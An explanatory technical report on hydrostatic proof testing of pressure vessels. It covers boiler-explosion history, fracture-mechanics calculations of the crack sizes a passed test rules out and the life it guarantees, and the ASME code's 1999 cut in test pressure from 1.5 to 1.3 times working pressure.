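# Hydrostatic proof testing of pressure vessels and what surviving the test proves about cracks

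## Pressure vessels, pressure tests and the growth of cracks

In a hydrostatic proof test, engineers fill a boiler, gas bottle or chemical reactor with water and pump it to a pressure above the highest it may carry in service. They do this before the vessel enters service and, in some industries, again every few years. The highest permitted service pressure is the working pressure (American codes call it the "maximum allowable working pressure"), and the test pressure divided by the working pressure is the proof factor. A vessel fails the test if it leaks or breaks. Passing shows that the vessel could carry the test pressure on that day. Whether it gives any assurance about the next year depends mostly on how large the cracks in the vessel's wall can be and how fast they grow.

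### The vessel and the stress in its wall

A pressure vessel is a closed container that holds a liquid or gas at a different pressure from the surrounding air. A boiler is a pressure vessel with a fire under or inside it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes the main American code. Its *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944) exclude vessels at or below 15 pounds per square inch (psi), about one atmosphere, and vessels with an inside diameter of 6 inches or less.

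Pressure inside a cylinder stretches the wall around its circumference. The stress in that direction is the hoop stress, and a balance of forces gives its size. Take a cylinder of inner radius r and wall thickness t, holding a pressure p, and imagine a cut along its axis, the method of Purdue University's *Axial and hoop stresses in thin-walled pressure vessels* (2023). Over a length L, the fluid pushes the two halves apart across a rectangle 2r wide, with a force of 2prL. Only two strips of wall hold the halves together. Each has an area of tL, so at a hoop stress σ they pull back with a force of 2σtL. The two forces must be equal, which leaves

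σ = pr/t

The result holds for walls much thinner than the radius, where the stress is nearly even through the thickness. The same method, applied to a cut straight across the cylinder, gives a stress along the axis of pr/2t, half the stress around the circumference.

In 1852 the U.S. Congress took as its standard a steamboat boiler 42 inches in diameter, with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, and allowed it a working pressure of 110 psi. The hoop stress at that pressure is 110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 psi, or about 64 megapascals (MPa). At the test pressure of 165 psi, it is 13,860 psi, or about 96 MPa. Stress rises in proportion to pressure as long as the wall stays elastic, so the proof factor (here 1.5) is also the ratio of the test stress to the working stress.

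ASME (1969), explaining its own design criteria, said that the standard rules for ordinary vessels set a wall thickness that keeps the hoop stress below an allowable value. The rules rely on a safety factor and requirements for design details to allow for the higher local stresses, and the thickness formula has no term for a crack.

### How the test goes

*Pressure Test Procedures* (2021), from the California particle physics laboratory SLAC, gives a typical sequence. A mechanic removes or clamps shut any relief valves that would open below the test pressure, and fits a gauge calibrated within the past year. Everyone not involved in the test leaves a marked zone. The mechanic then fills the vessel with water and vents as much air as practical, because trapped air would store far more energy than the water does. The mechanic then raises the vessel to the test pressure, which should be done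 slowly according to a summary of hydrostatic testing by the standards body ASTM (2022). The mechanic holds the pressure for a specified time and watches the gauge for any drop.

In ASTM's outline, someone checks for leaks after the vessel has held the test pressure for the required time. Many crews lower the pressure before checking, so that nobody has to examine a weld up close while the vessel is under the highest load it will ever carry. SLAC requires this reduction for gas tests, which are more dangerous. If the vessel leaks, the mechanic either rejects it or has it repaired and repeats the test, starting with the filling. A permanently distorted vessel must also be rejected or repaired. Finally, the mechanic relieves the pressure, drains the water and puts the relief valves back.

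On the most cautious reading, an owner can conclude very little from a pass. *System Integrity Verification Through Pressure Testing* (2024), an Inspectioneering article for plant inspectors, states that a pass shows only that the part is not leaking during the test, and does not necessarily indicate general soundness or future performance.

### Boiler explosions and the first code

In 1815 a cast-iron boiler in London exploded because one side of the casting was too thin. In 1817 a parliamentary committee recommended that boilers be made of wrought iron instead of cast iron, be inspected and tested, and have two safety valves, each set to a third of the test pressure. That amounts to a proof factor of three. Marten, the chief engineer of an English boiler insurance company, gives this account in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872).

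In 1866, Marten presented a count of 1,046 boiler explosions and 4,076 deaths. He could assign no cause to 397 of the explosions and warned that many of his other attributions were probably wrong. He attributed 145 to worn-out or corroded boilers, 137 to excess pressure (often because someone had wedged or overweighted a safety valve), and 125 to faulty construction or late repair. Testing a new boiler can reveal bad construction but not corrosion that develops over the next ten years. Marten thought gradual weakening, which left boilers unable to bear even their ordinary pressure, was far more common than a sudden surge in pressure.

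After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830 and killed some 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its team burst boilers in a quarry and showed, among other things, that a boiler can explode without a sudden rise in pressure. Congress was at first unsure what to do about testing, and in an act before 1852 it told a group of examiners to report whether hydrostatic pressure "or what other plan" was best. The 1852 act required inspectors to test each boiler on passenger steamers hydrostatically before use and every year afterwards. For high-pressure boilers, the ratio of test pressure to working pressure had to be 165 to 110. Low-pressure boilers could normally work at up to three quarters of the test pressure, a proof factor of 1.33.

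In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi compiled boiler explosion rates for the western rivers. The rate fell from about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 8 in 1852 and about 2 in 1853. They credit the 1852 law, which required pressure tests, with a dramatic initial effect, but most of the improvement had come before it, from better pumps, gauges and boiler-making. The law also covered safety valves, water supply and the employment of engineers, so nobody can say how much of the later drop came from the pressure test.

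Boilers on land became more common and ran at higher pressures. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives typical ratings of 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, and counts more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s. On 20 March 1905 (the date in the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster*, 2018), a boiler exploded and tore through a four-storey shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015), a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, an inspection and insurance firm, found no carelessness and believed the explosion "was caused by a defect that was impossible to discover".

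Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. ASME appointed a committee in 1911 to draft rules that other states could adopt, and some manufacturers and railroad managers fought it. The first edition of the code is dated 1914, and ASME published it in 1915 as a single 114-page book.

Old riveted boilers had many places where a defect could go unseen. In a lap seam, one plate overlaps the next, so the shell is not quite round there and the metal at the joint bends a little whenever the pressure changes. John Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, says that cracks in these seams develop slowly, and that this is why the ASME code prohibits lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old in high-pressure service. Improving on this crude age limit requires a way to calculate when a crack becomes dangerous.

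### Stress intensity and fracture toughness

Ordinary strength calculations compare the stress in a part with the strength of the material. This does not work at the tip of a sharp crack, where the theoretical stress in an elastic material is infinite however light the load. Fracture mechanics, the study of cracked parts, uses a different measure, the stress intensity K, which gives the severity of the whole field of stress around the tip:

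K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress the wall would carry at that place if it had no crack. For a crack that runs lengthwise along a cylinder, σ is the hoop stress. The crack size a is the depth of a crack that starts at a surface, or half the length of one that goes right through the wall. Y is a dimensionless number that depends on the shapes of the crack and the part, and the textbook *Mechanics of Materials 2* gives 1.12 for the simplest case, a shallow crack at an edge. With stress in megapascals and length in metres, K has the unit MPa√m.

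A shallow edge crack 1 mm deep, under a stress of 100 MPa, therefore has K = 1.12 × 100 × √(π × 0.001), or about 6.3 MPa√m. Doubling the stress doubles K, as does making the crack four times as deep at the same stress.

Each material can stand only so much. When K reaches the fracture toughness, the crack runs, usually too fast for anyone to intervene. For a thick part the criterion is

K = KIc

In KIc, the "I" stands for the opening mode, in which the load pulls the faces of the crack straight apart, and the "c" stands for critical. KIc is the plane-strain value, which applies when the surrounding metal is thick enough to keep the material at the crack tip from contracting sideways. Thin plate of the same alloy is usually tougher because the tip can deform more before it breaks. Toughness is different from strength, and stronger materials typically have lower toughness, according to MechaniCalc's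 engineering reference page *Fracture Mechanics*. A designer who picks a stronger steel and thins the wall to match may therefore end up with a vessel that tolerates only much smaller cracks.

### How a crack grows below that level

A crack whose stress intensity factor K is below the material's fracture toughness does not spread rapidly, but it may still grow slowly. This subcritical crack growth has three main causes in metal vessels.

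Repeated loading is the most familiar, under the name of fatigue. Marten had already described boilers with flat ends that sprang in and out "like drum heads" at every change of pressure, to the injury of the joint around them. Each time a vessel fills and empties, K at a crack tip swings from a minimum to a maximum, and the crack may lengthen by a tiny amount. Writing ΔK for the size of that swing and da/dN for the growth per cycle, the usual description is a power law that carries the names of Paris and Erdogan:

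da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

C and m are constants that a laboratory measures for the material. For many steels m is close to 3, so doubling ΔK makes a crack grow about eight times as fast. K rises with the size of the crack, so the crack grows faster as it gets larger. Glinka (2014), in *The Fracture Mechanics Method*, describes how engineers use the law to calculate a lifetime. They start from an initial crack size, add up the growth cycle by cycle, and count the cycles until the crack reaches its final size. The result depends heavily on the initial size, since most of the cycles pass while the crack is small. Below a certain ΔK, the fatigue threshold, growth is too slow to measure and the power law no longer applies.

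Stress corrosion can grow a crack under a steady load, without any load cycles. Certain fluids attack certain metals at the crack tip, where the stress keeps exposing fresh surface. Engineers describe the growth by its speed, da/dt. Each pairing of metal and fluid has, at least approximately, a threshold stress intensity below which a crack does not grow. Above the threshold, the crack grows until its stress intensity, K, reaches the toughness and the vessel breaks. The threshold can be far below the toughness, and it depends on both the metal and the fluid, so a value measured in one fluid should not be used for another.

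The remaining cause is hydrogen, whose atoms are small enough to diffuse through solid steel. They may come from compressed hydrogen in the vessel, a corrosion reaction or a damp weld, and they gather just ahead of a crack tip, where the tension is greatest. There they reduce the load that the metal can bear, so a crack can extend under steady stress. Hydrogen from corrosion also drives some stress corrosion, so the two causes are not always distinct. Again there is a threshold, which depends on the steel and the conditions.

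### Steel in the cold

Ferritic steels, the ordinary carbon and low-alloy grades used in most large vessels, lose toughness as they cool through a range called the transition temperature. When the steel is warm, the metal at a crack tip flows before it breaks, which absorbs a great deal of energy. As the steel cools, it resists flow more strongly, so the stress at the tip rises until grains split along flat crystal planes with little deformation. The transition temperature differs from one steel to another, and welding, ageing or radiation can raise it.

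A crack that is harmless when a vessel is hot may therefore cause it to fail at the same pressure on a winter morning. For a long time designers handled this without calculating K. ASME's 1969 criteria list brittle fracture, stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue among the ways a vessel can fail, but they rely on material choice to prevent brittle fracture and make the designer responsible for corrosion.

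### What engineers use the test for

Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994), in *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, reviewed the practice for NASA, which tests rocket engines and tanks as well as gas bottles. The oldest use of proof testing is to expose gross errors in material or workmanship, which show up as a crack, a leak or a burst, and the test has sometimes revealed a bad design. It also checks that the seals work. The test can also relieve residual stresses left by welding and forming. The most highly stressed spots yield slightly under the overload, which can leave them with less tension, or even in compression, when the pressure comes off. Engineers can also fix strain gauges to the vessel during the test and compare the readings with their stress calculations.

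The remaining use on their list, flaw screening, is much newer than the others. Chell and colleagues write that before 1959 engineers ran proof tests to expose deficiencies in material and manufacture, but did not quantify what a pass meant for later service. That year, engineers first used fracture mechanics to interpret the result, in work that Tiffany and Masters reported some years later. A crack above a certain size would have grown unstably at the test pressure, so a vessel that survived has no crack above that size, provided that the calculation used the right stress, crack shape and toughness.

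## What surviving a test proves about cracks, worked through for one steel vessel

After numerous missiles failed at launch from Cape Canaveral, engineers began using pressure tests of rocket motor cases and propellant tanks to look for cracks. The idea came from C. F. Tiffany and J. N. Masters of Boeing, according to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, a chapter of the US Air Force's handbook on damage-tolerant structures. Their *Applied Fracture Mechanics* (1965) treated the test as a way to determine the size of the largest flaw that a pressure vessel could still contain after passing it.

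The argument starts from a vessel that has just passed the test, and so has no crack above a calculable size, the screened crack size. Pressure in service is lower than in the test, so a crack must grow to a larger size, the critical crack size, before the vessel breaks. That growth takes time, so the vessel will last at least as long as a crack of the screened size would take to become critical. It will probably last longer, since its largest crack may be much smaller than the screened size, or it may have no significant crack at all.

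An engineer can also start with the planned service life and work back to the test it requires. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method* explains that Tiffany and Masters did this, choosing a test severe enough to break any structure whose cracks could grow to failure within that life. The method doesn't require finding any cracks, which appealed to the Air Force because its other inspection tools could not reliably detect them even when they were close to critical size.

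### The square law

The relation between the two crack sizes follows from K = Yσ√(πa). Call the service stress σ and the proof factor α, so that the test stress is ασ. A crack of the screened size a_s just reaches the fracture toughness in the test, and a crack of the critical size a_c just reaches it in service:

KIc = Yασ√(πa_s) and KIc = Yσ√(πa_c)

If the toughness and the crack shape are the same on both occasions, KIc and Y cancel, which leaves

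a_c / a_s = α²

Tiffany and Lorenz had already derived this law in *An Investigation of Low-Cycle Fatigue Failures Using Applied Fracture Mechanics* (1964), a Boeing report for the Air Force. With a proof factor of 1.4, the largest crack that can survive the test is 1/1.96, or 51 percent, of the critical size. With a factor of 1.1, it is 83 percent. The percentage is the same throughout the vessel, but the size in inches varies because welds, plates and forgings differ in toughness.

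To turn a percentage into a lifetime, Tiffany and Lorenz loaded notched bars and cracked plates repeatedly until they broke, and plotted the number of cycles against the starting K as a fraction of KIc. For a crack that has barely survived a proof test, that fraction is 1/α in service, so the engineer can read the minimum number of cycles off the plot. For a hypothetical titanium tank, tested at 1.4 times its operating stress and used in extreme cold, this minimum was about 150 cycles. If the operator cut the stress by a fifth after 140 cycles, the tank would last at least another 120.

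They then checked the method on six steel tanks, 17 inches in diameter, with artificial cracks in their walls. They burst two and cycled the other four to failure, and found that they could predict the tanks' lives well enough from the small specimens. To protect the people working on the tanks, the team had proof tested them before cutting the cracks. The experiment therefore checked the growth calculation but not the screening, which is the other half of the argument. They concluded only that using proof tests in design "appears to be possible".

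### The handbook's steel vessel

AFGROW's *Examples*, from the same Air Force handbook, works through the calculation for a steel cylinder 40 inches in diameter with a wall 0.4 inches thick. Its working pressure is 2,000 psi, which gives a hoop stress of 2,000 × 20 / 0.4 = 100,000 psi, or 100 ksi (thousands of psi). The fracture toughness is 90 ksi√in, about 99 MPa√m. Five times a day the pressure rises to its maximum and falls to a quarter of that, and the vessel spends half its time at the maximum. The owner wants to inspect it once a year, by proof test alone, with a safety margin of two on life, so the test must guarantee two years of life.

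The crack in the example is a semicircle on the surface, running lengthwise. For that shape

K = 1.12 × (2/π) × σ√(πa)

where a is the depth. At the full wall thickness of 0.4 inches, K is 80 ksi√in, which is still below the toughness. But once the crack breaks through, it becomes a slot 0.8 inches long with a K of about 112, and the vessel fails (whether a vessel leaks first is a question of its own). The life therefore ends at 0.4 inches. The square law on its own would put the critical size at 0.51 inches, deeper than the wall.

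Two kinds of subcritical crack growth are at work. Fatigue growth per cycle rises roughly as the cube of the swing in K. Stress corrosion starts only when K passes a threshold of 65 ksi√in, and it counts for half of each day, while the pressure is up. AFGROW adds the two rates together, as a first approximation, and works back from the final depth:

| Crack depth (in) | K in service (ksi√in) | Fatigue to next depth (in/day) | Stress corrosion to next depth (in/day) | Days to next depth | Days left |
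|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.189 | 55 | 0.000113 | 0 | 318.6 | 861.1 |
| 0.225 | 60 | 0.000146 | 0 | 267.8 | 542.5 |
| 0.264 | 65 | 0.000182 | 0.000186 | 114.9 | 274.7 |
| 0.307 | 70 | 0.000225 | 0.000282 | 89.5 | 159.8 |
| 0.352 | 75 | 0.000274 | 0.000416 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| 0.400 | 80 | – | – | – | 0 |

Two years is 730 days, which falls between the first two rows, and AFGROW gives a crack depth of 0.20 inches from a curve through the points. The test must break any vessel with a lengthwise crack deeper than that, so the test stress must be high enough to bring a 0.20-inch crack to a K of 90. That stress is about 159 ksi, or about 80 percent of the steel's yield strength. The test pressure is then about 3,185 psi, and the proof factor is 1.59.

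### What other proof factors would buy

The same table shows what the owner would get from a milder test. The comparison below is this report's own calculation, not AFGROW's. It finds the screened crack for each proof factor from the formula for K and interpolates linearly between rows of the growth table.

| Proof factor | Test pressure (psi) | Screened crack (in) | Guaranteed life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
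| 1.59 | 3,185 | 0.20 | 760 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 0.225 | 540 |
| 1.4 | 2,800 | 0.26 | 310 |
| 1.3 | 2,600 | 0.30 | 180 |
| 1.2 | 2,400 | 0.35 | 70 |

A proof factor of about 1.6 guarantees the two years, 1.5 guarantees about a year and a half, and 1.3 guarantees only six months. The guaranteed life falls much faster than the test pressure because a lower pressure lets larger cracks survive, and a larger crack grows faster and has less far to grow before the vessel fails. Below a factor of about 1.39 (90 divided by 65), the largest surviving crack is also above the stress corrosion threshold from its first day in service. At 1.125 the test guarantees nothing, since a vessel with a crack almost through the wall would pass.

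Guaranteeing a longer life requires a higher test pressure. Chell and colleagues mention that the aerospace industry sometimes asks for a calculated life four times as long as the interval between tests. If the handbook's fatigue rates also hold for smaller cracks, a four-year guarantee for this vessel would need a proof factor of roughly 1.9. The test stress would then be about 95 percent of yield, where a calculation that treats the steel as elastic is unreliable.

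### High toughness for the test, low toughness for service

Tougher metal holds larger cracks without breaking, so a vessel tougher than its data sheet can pass a proof test with a larger crack than the calculation allows. Engineers normally assume that a material is weak when they are unsure of its strength, but that can be dangerous here. The cautious assumption is high toughness when calculating the largest crack that could survive the test, and low toughness when calculating the smallest crack that could break the vessel in service. Chell and colleagues describe how both values could apply to a single crack, whose tip sits in tougher metal during the test and later grows into less tough metal.

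If the worked vessel is still tested at 3,185 psi but its steel has a toughness of 100 ksi√in instead of 90, the largest crack that could survive the test increases by a factor of (100/90)², from 0.20 to 0.247 inches. This 11 percent error in toughness cuts the guaranteed life by about half, from about 760 days to about 390. A low toughness in service does less harm here. At 75 ksi√in, the vessel would break at a crack depth of 0.352 inches instead of 0.4 and lose only the last 70 days of its life.

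The high toughness value shortens this vessel's life so much because the wall is thin. A crack goes through the wall at 0.4 inches, however tough the steel is. In a much thicker vessel where cracks grew only by fatigue, tougher steel would raise the critical crack size as well as the size of the largest crack that could survive the test, and the same 11 percent increase in toughness would shorten the life by only about a tenth.

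The US military's guide for aircraft structures, as AFGROW quotes it, requires engineers to use an "upper-bound of the material fracture toughness data" when they calculate the crack size screened by the test. But the standard military handbook of material properties gave only averages, spreads and extremes for toughness, without the statistical backing it had for yield strength, so the buyer and builder would have to agree on what counts as an upper bound.

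Unknown patches of bad metal turn out to be less of a worry. Guy, Mershon and Snyder (1971), in *The Use of Linear Elastic Fracture Mechanics in Viking Pressure Vessel Design*, considered a tank for NASA's Viking Mars spacecraft with a badly made weld of low toughness. Either the weld breaks in the test, or any crack in it must be smaller than the calculated size, and by just enough to keep K at the same fraction of the local toughness. This is right as long as the crack stays in that patch and the patch is no less tough in service than it was in the test. Chell and colleagues accept a single toughness value for both calculations on much the same terms, if the metal does not vary significantly where the crack would grow. (Some engineers deliberately test in the cold, where many steels are less tough and the screened crack is smaller.)

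### What has to be true

Even with the right toughness, the guarantee covers only the places that the test loads. A crack that runs around the girth of a cylinder is loaded by the axial stress, which is half the hoop stress. In the handbook's test that is about 80 ksi, and a semicircular girth crack almost through the wall would reach a K of only 64, so the vessel would pass. In service, pressure alone would load that crack even less, but a pipe that pulled or bent the vessel could load it much more. AFGROW therefore limits the result to lengthwise cracks in the centre section of the vessel.

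The test load also has to be of the same kind as the service load. Chell and colleagues point out that a part may be at most risk during start-up, when uneven heating stresses it, while the proof test applies only internal pressure. Goyal, Rome and colleagues report in *Best Practices, Lessons Learned, and Examples on the Application of Damage Tolerance* that mechanical loads usually cannot reproduce the internal thermal stresses of heat shields and rocket nozzles with much confidence. They regard a proof test of a rocket engine's spinning parts as a check on workmanship that is rarely enough to screen for flaws.

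A proof test doesn't measure how fast a crack grows, so the growth rate must come from laboratory tests that reproduce the vessel's service conditions. Tiffany and Lorenz noticed wide scatter in the results from their steel bars and suspected humidity. When they wrapped several notches in damp cloth, the bars broke in less than a tenth of the usual number of cycles. They then dried the cracks in their remaining specimens and tanks with a dehydrating powder, so their growth data for the tanks describe dry cracks. The guaranteed life also depends on how often the vessel is pressurized. For the handbook's vessel, it would fall from about 760 days to about 430 if the owner ran ten pressure cycles a day instead of five.

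An engineer can avoid using the crack growth rate where the load is steady. Viking's tanks would see few pressure cycles but had to hold pressure all the way to Mars. Guy and colleagues describe a rule that kept the largest surviving crack below the threshold stress intensity, so that it should not grow. For the handbook's steel, the same rule would require a proof factor of at least 90/65, or 1.39. Viking's engineers then multiplied the factor by a safety tolerance of 1.15, or 1.35 where a burst could endanger people. The smaller tolerance would raise this steel's factor to 1.6, but the engineer would still have to account for fatigue.

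Finally, the guarantee depends on the shape of the crack. If the handbook's vessel contained a long, shallow scratch instead of a semicircular crack, the formula for K would lose its factor of 2/π, and the deepest scratch that could survive the test would be only 0.08 inches. In service, that scratch would break the vessel once it reached a depth of about 0.21 inches. It starts at the same K as the semicircular crack and grows at the same rate, but it has less distance to grow before the vessel breaks. By a rough calculation with the handbook's growth rates, the guarantee shrinks from two years to slightly under one. Real cracks can also change shape, because a shallow crack tends to deepen faster than it lengthens. Chell and colleagues describe a lengthy method that takes a range of shapes that could just survive the test, follows each one as it changes, and uses the shortest life. They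 thought it better to treat an uncertain shape as a matter of probability.

Geometry can also cause departures from the square law. In another of AFGROW's examples, with cracks at the edge of a hole, raising the proof factor from 1.23 to 1.5 halves the screened crack size, from 0.05 to about 0.025 inches, whereas the square law predicts a reduction of only a third. A small crack there sits in the concentrated stress beside the hole, so Y is larger for it than for a longer crack.

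### Why tough metals screen poorly

Designers want tough steel in a pressure vessel, but toughness makes the proof test worse at finding cracks, because the largest crack that can survive the test grows with the square of the toughness. If the handbook's steel had a toughness of 120 ksi√in, a test at 1.5 times working pressure could miss a crack almost all the way through the wall. A higher test pressure would reveal smaller cracks, but it can't be raised far before the sound parts of the vessel begin to yield.

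In very tough metal, a crack may never run as KIc describes. Instead, the metal left around it stretches until it gives way, a failure called plastic collapse. Chell and colleagues note that cracks in such parts are usually deep by the time they cause failure at either the test load or the service load. The gap between the screened and critical sizes is then small, so the test guarantees room for only a little crack growth. The gap is also small in thin walls. They suggest that simple, cheap inspection may be better for ductile parts, and conclude that proof testing best suits structures that tolerate cracks badly.

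The calculation also becomes less reliable. According to AFGROW, the elastic formulas give only rough estimates once the metal yields widely, but should err on the safe side by overstating the size of crack that survives. *Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels* gives evidence against relying on that, from two pipes of tough carbon steel with long cracks right through their walls. One pipe failed in the hydrostatic test and the other during later load cycles. The elastic method underestimated the size of the screened crack, and for tests at low proof levels it predicted too long a life. A plastic collapse calculation predicted the size accurately when it used a measured value for the stress at which the steel flowed.

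The two sides probably disagree because they hold different things fixed. For a given toughness, yielding at the crack tip makes a crack more dangerous than the elastic formula suggests. But ductile steel becomes harder to tear as the tear lengthens, so a crack can start to grow during the test and stop before the vessel fails. An engineer who uses the toughness at the start of tearing will then conclude that the test has ruled out cracks that are still there.

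### A guarantee or a probability

The calculation for the handbook's vessel is deterministic: it takes one value for each quantity and produces one minimum life. For the result to be safe, every value has to be pessimistic, and Chell and colleagues found that this often removes most or all of the margin. With a test toughness of 100 and a service toughness of 75, the vessel's minimum life falls from two years to about 320 days, without allowing for a different crack shape or a damp environment. The test may still have removed most of the bad vessels, though an owner might conclude from such a result that it is worthless.

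Alternatively, we can estimate how much the test lowers the chance of failure in service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vessel in 100 leaves the factory with a crack 0.22 inches deep. The handbook's test raises K at such a crack to about 94 ksi√in. If one vessel in five is tough enough to withstand that, about one in 500 of the vessels that pass will still have the crack, compared with one in 100 before the test.

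Chell and colleagues preferred this reading and expected it to be "far more effective" than a purely deterministic one. Owners can also use it to set the proof factor. A higher test pressure breaks more vessels on the test stand, including some that would have served safely, but leaves fewer to break in use, so an owner can weigh losses in testing against failures in service. This reading might also explain why Rocketdyne, the rocket engine maker, saw better survival in service when it pressurised its ductile parts several times in the proof test. The result puzzled engineers because, on the deterministic reading, the extra cycles could only enlarge the cracks.

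A probabilistic calculation requires data on how crack sizes, toughness and loads vary across many vessels, and in 1994 most aerospace databases held single design values. It also requires choosing an acceptable chance of failure, which testing cannot determine. Chell and colleagues recommended replacing the deterministic steps one at a time as data became available. Where there were too few data, they saw no alternative to the deterministic calculation.

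## The ASME test pressure and its cut from 1.5 to 1.3 times working pressure

The engineer in the handbook's example chose a proof factor to suit the life the owner wanted. Most builders of American pressure vessels instead take the factor from the ASME code. Section VIII, Division 1, the part of the code for ordinary pressure vessels, still required a hydrostatic test at 1.5 times working pressure in 1992, as *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017) shows in its comparison of old and new editions for the US pipeline regulator. In 1999 ASME lowered the factor to 1.3, in the same addenda that let designers put more stress on the steel.

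### What changed in 1999

The allowable stress, which sets a vessel's wall thickness, is the lower of two limits except in very hot service. One is two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which the steel begins to deform permanently. The other is the tensile strength, the highest stress a test bar bears before it breaks, divided by a design factor. The 1999 addenda cut the design factor from 4 to 3.5 and left the yield limit unchanged, according to The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), which summarises an article in ASME's magazine.

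For a steel with a tensile strength of 60 ksi, and enough yield strength for the tensile limit to apply, the two changes work out like this:

| | Before 1999 | After 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowable stress (ksi) | 60 / 4 = 15.0 | 60 / 3.5 = 17.1 |
| Test stress (ksi) | 1.5 × 15.0 = 22.5 | 1.3 × 17.1 = 22.3 |
| Critical crack size / screened crack size | 1.5² = 2.25 | 1.3² = 1.69 |

The allowable stress rises by 14 percent, so a vessel for the same pressure can have a wall one-eighth thinner. The lower test multiple almost cancels this rise, so the test stress stays near 22.4 ksi and the test screens out cracks of about the same size as before. But the thinner wall carries more stress in service, which reduces the critical crack size by 23 percent. A crack that survives the test therefore has less room to grow before it becomes critical, almost entirely because of the higher service stress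 and only slightly because of the change in test stress.

The minimum life shrinks by more than the ratio suggests. If cracks grow only by fatigue, at a rate that rises as the cube of the swing in K, a crack of a given size now grows about one and a half times as fast, and it has less far to go. Adding up the growth from the screened size to the critical size gives a guaranteed life of about 46 percent of the old one. (This assumes a wall much thicker than the cracks, and a crack that keeps its shape.)

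The effect is different for a steel whose allowable stress is set by the yield limit. Suppose the tensile strength is still 60 ksi but the yield strength is only 22.5 ksi. The allowable stress was 15 ksi before 1999 and still is, so the wall is no thinner, but the test stress drops from 22.5 to 19.5 ksi. The critical crack stays the same size and the screened crack becomes a third larger. Their ratio is again 1.69, and the guaranteed fatigue life falls to about 60 percent of what it was.

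### The committee's reasons

Most of the recorded reasons concern the design factor. Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder traced its history in a 1998 guide to the boiler code, which Oland and colleagues reprint in part. The factor was 5 until the Second World War, when the committee lowered it to 4 to save steel. Most other countries did not limit stress by tensile strength in this way, so foreign builders could design to yield strength alone and use higher stresses. Bernstein and Yoder write that this put users of the ASME code at a disadvantage in world markets.

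In 1996 the code committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a group with close ties to them, whether a lower factor would be safe. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) contains the technical case. It reviews burst tests, failure records, toughness requirements, foreign codes, and improvements in materials, welding and examination since the code adopted the factor of 4. The Hendrix Group Reporter gives similar reasons for the decision, citing better steelmaking, welding and inspection, and better knowledge of fracture toughness.

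This is a reasonable case for expecting fewer and smaller cracks in a new vessel, but it does not make the pressure test better at finding the ones that remain. On a probabilistic reading of the test, an owner could have as much assurance as before, because fewer bad vessels reach it. A deterministic reading assumes the worst crack that could have survived, and by that measure the owner has lost more than half of the guarantee.

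The committee most likely cut the test factor to avoid yielding the vessel. A wall designed to two-thirds of its yield strength reaches yield at 1.5 times working pressure, so any excess pressure during the test could stretch it permanently. Oland and colleagues point out that a test above 1.5 could distort a vessel enough for the inspector to reject it. At 1.3 times working pressure, the same wall reaches only 87 percent of yield. If the committee had raised the allowable stress and kept the old factor, the test stress in the 60 ksi steel would have risen to 25.7 ksi.

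The code's allowance for fire was also a reason not to cut the test pressure much further. During a fire, the pressure in a vessel may rise to 1.21 times working pressure before the relief valves must stop the rise. A hydrostatic test at 1.3 times working pressure still exceeds that, so the pressure in service should never exceed the test pressure.

### Objections from the states

ASME writes the code, but states and cities decide whether to enforce it. To get the higher stresses into use quickly, ASME first issued them in 1998 as code cases, rulings it can publish faster than amendments. Bernstein and Yoder report that some jurisdictions were reluctant to accept them or had no ready way to do so.

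Indiana's regulators worried more specifically about vessels already in service. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* explains that they expected owners to recalculate old vessels with the new stresses, either to justify a higher pressure or temperature or to keep using a wall that had worn thin. The board decided that nobody could use a stress above the one in the code edition the vessel was built to, and it unanimously reaffirmed this in March 2007.

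The board seems right, because ASME justified the new factor by better steel, welding and inspection, and an old vessel has none of these. Rerating also reduces the margin that the vessel's original test demonstrated. If a vessel of 60 ksi steel passed at 22.5 ksi in 1980 and its owner now rerates it to 17.1 ksi, its proof factor falls from 1.5 to 1.31, and any cracks in it have had decades to grow since the test.

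### How UG-99 sets the pressure

The rule for hydrostatic tests is paragraph UG-99 of Division 1. Lower, Oland and Rose (2022), in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, set out its 2007 and 2021 wording side by side, and the factor of 1.3 is the same in both. ASME has since published editions in 2023 and 2025, and a builder must use an edition that is current when the customer orders the vessel. In the 2021 edition the minimum test pressure is

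P_test = 1.3 × P_working × (S_test / S_design)

S_test is the material's allowable stress at the test temperature, and S_design is its allowable stress at the vessel's design temperature. The formula includes this fraction because steel weakens when hot, while the test uses cool water.

Suppose a reactor has a working pressure of 200 psi and is made of a steel whose allowable stress is 17.1 ksi at the test temperature and an assumed 11.4 ksi at the design temperature. Its wall is just thick enough to keep the stress at 11.4 ksi in service. A test at 1.3 times the working pressure, or 260 psi, would raise the stress to only 14.8 ksi, less than the 17.1 ksi the code allows for the same steel in everyday service in a cold vessel. UG-99 therefore multiplies the 260 psi by the ratio of the two allowable stresses, 1.5, and requires a test at 390 psi. This raises the stress to 22.2 ksi, the same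 as in the test of a cold vessel.

If a vessel contains several materials, the builder uses the lowest ratio among them to avoid overloading the material that weakens least. The test can then be mild for the others. If the reactor's nozzles were made of an alloy with a ratio of 1.1, the whole vessel would need a test pressure of only 286 psi, and the stress in the shell would reach 16.3 ksi. The 2021 edition leaves bolts out of this comparison unless the test would load them above 90 percent of their yield strength.

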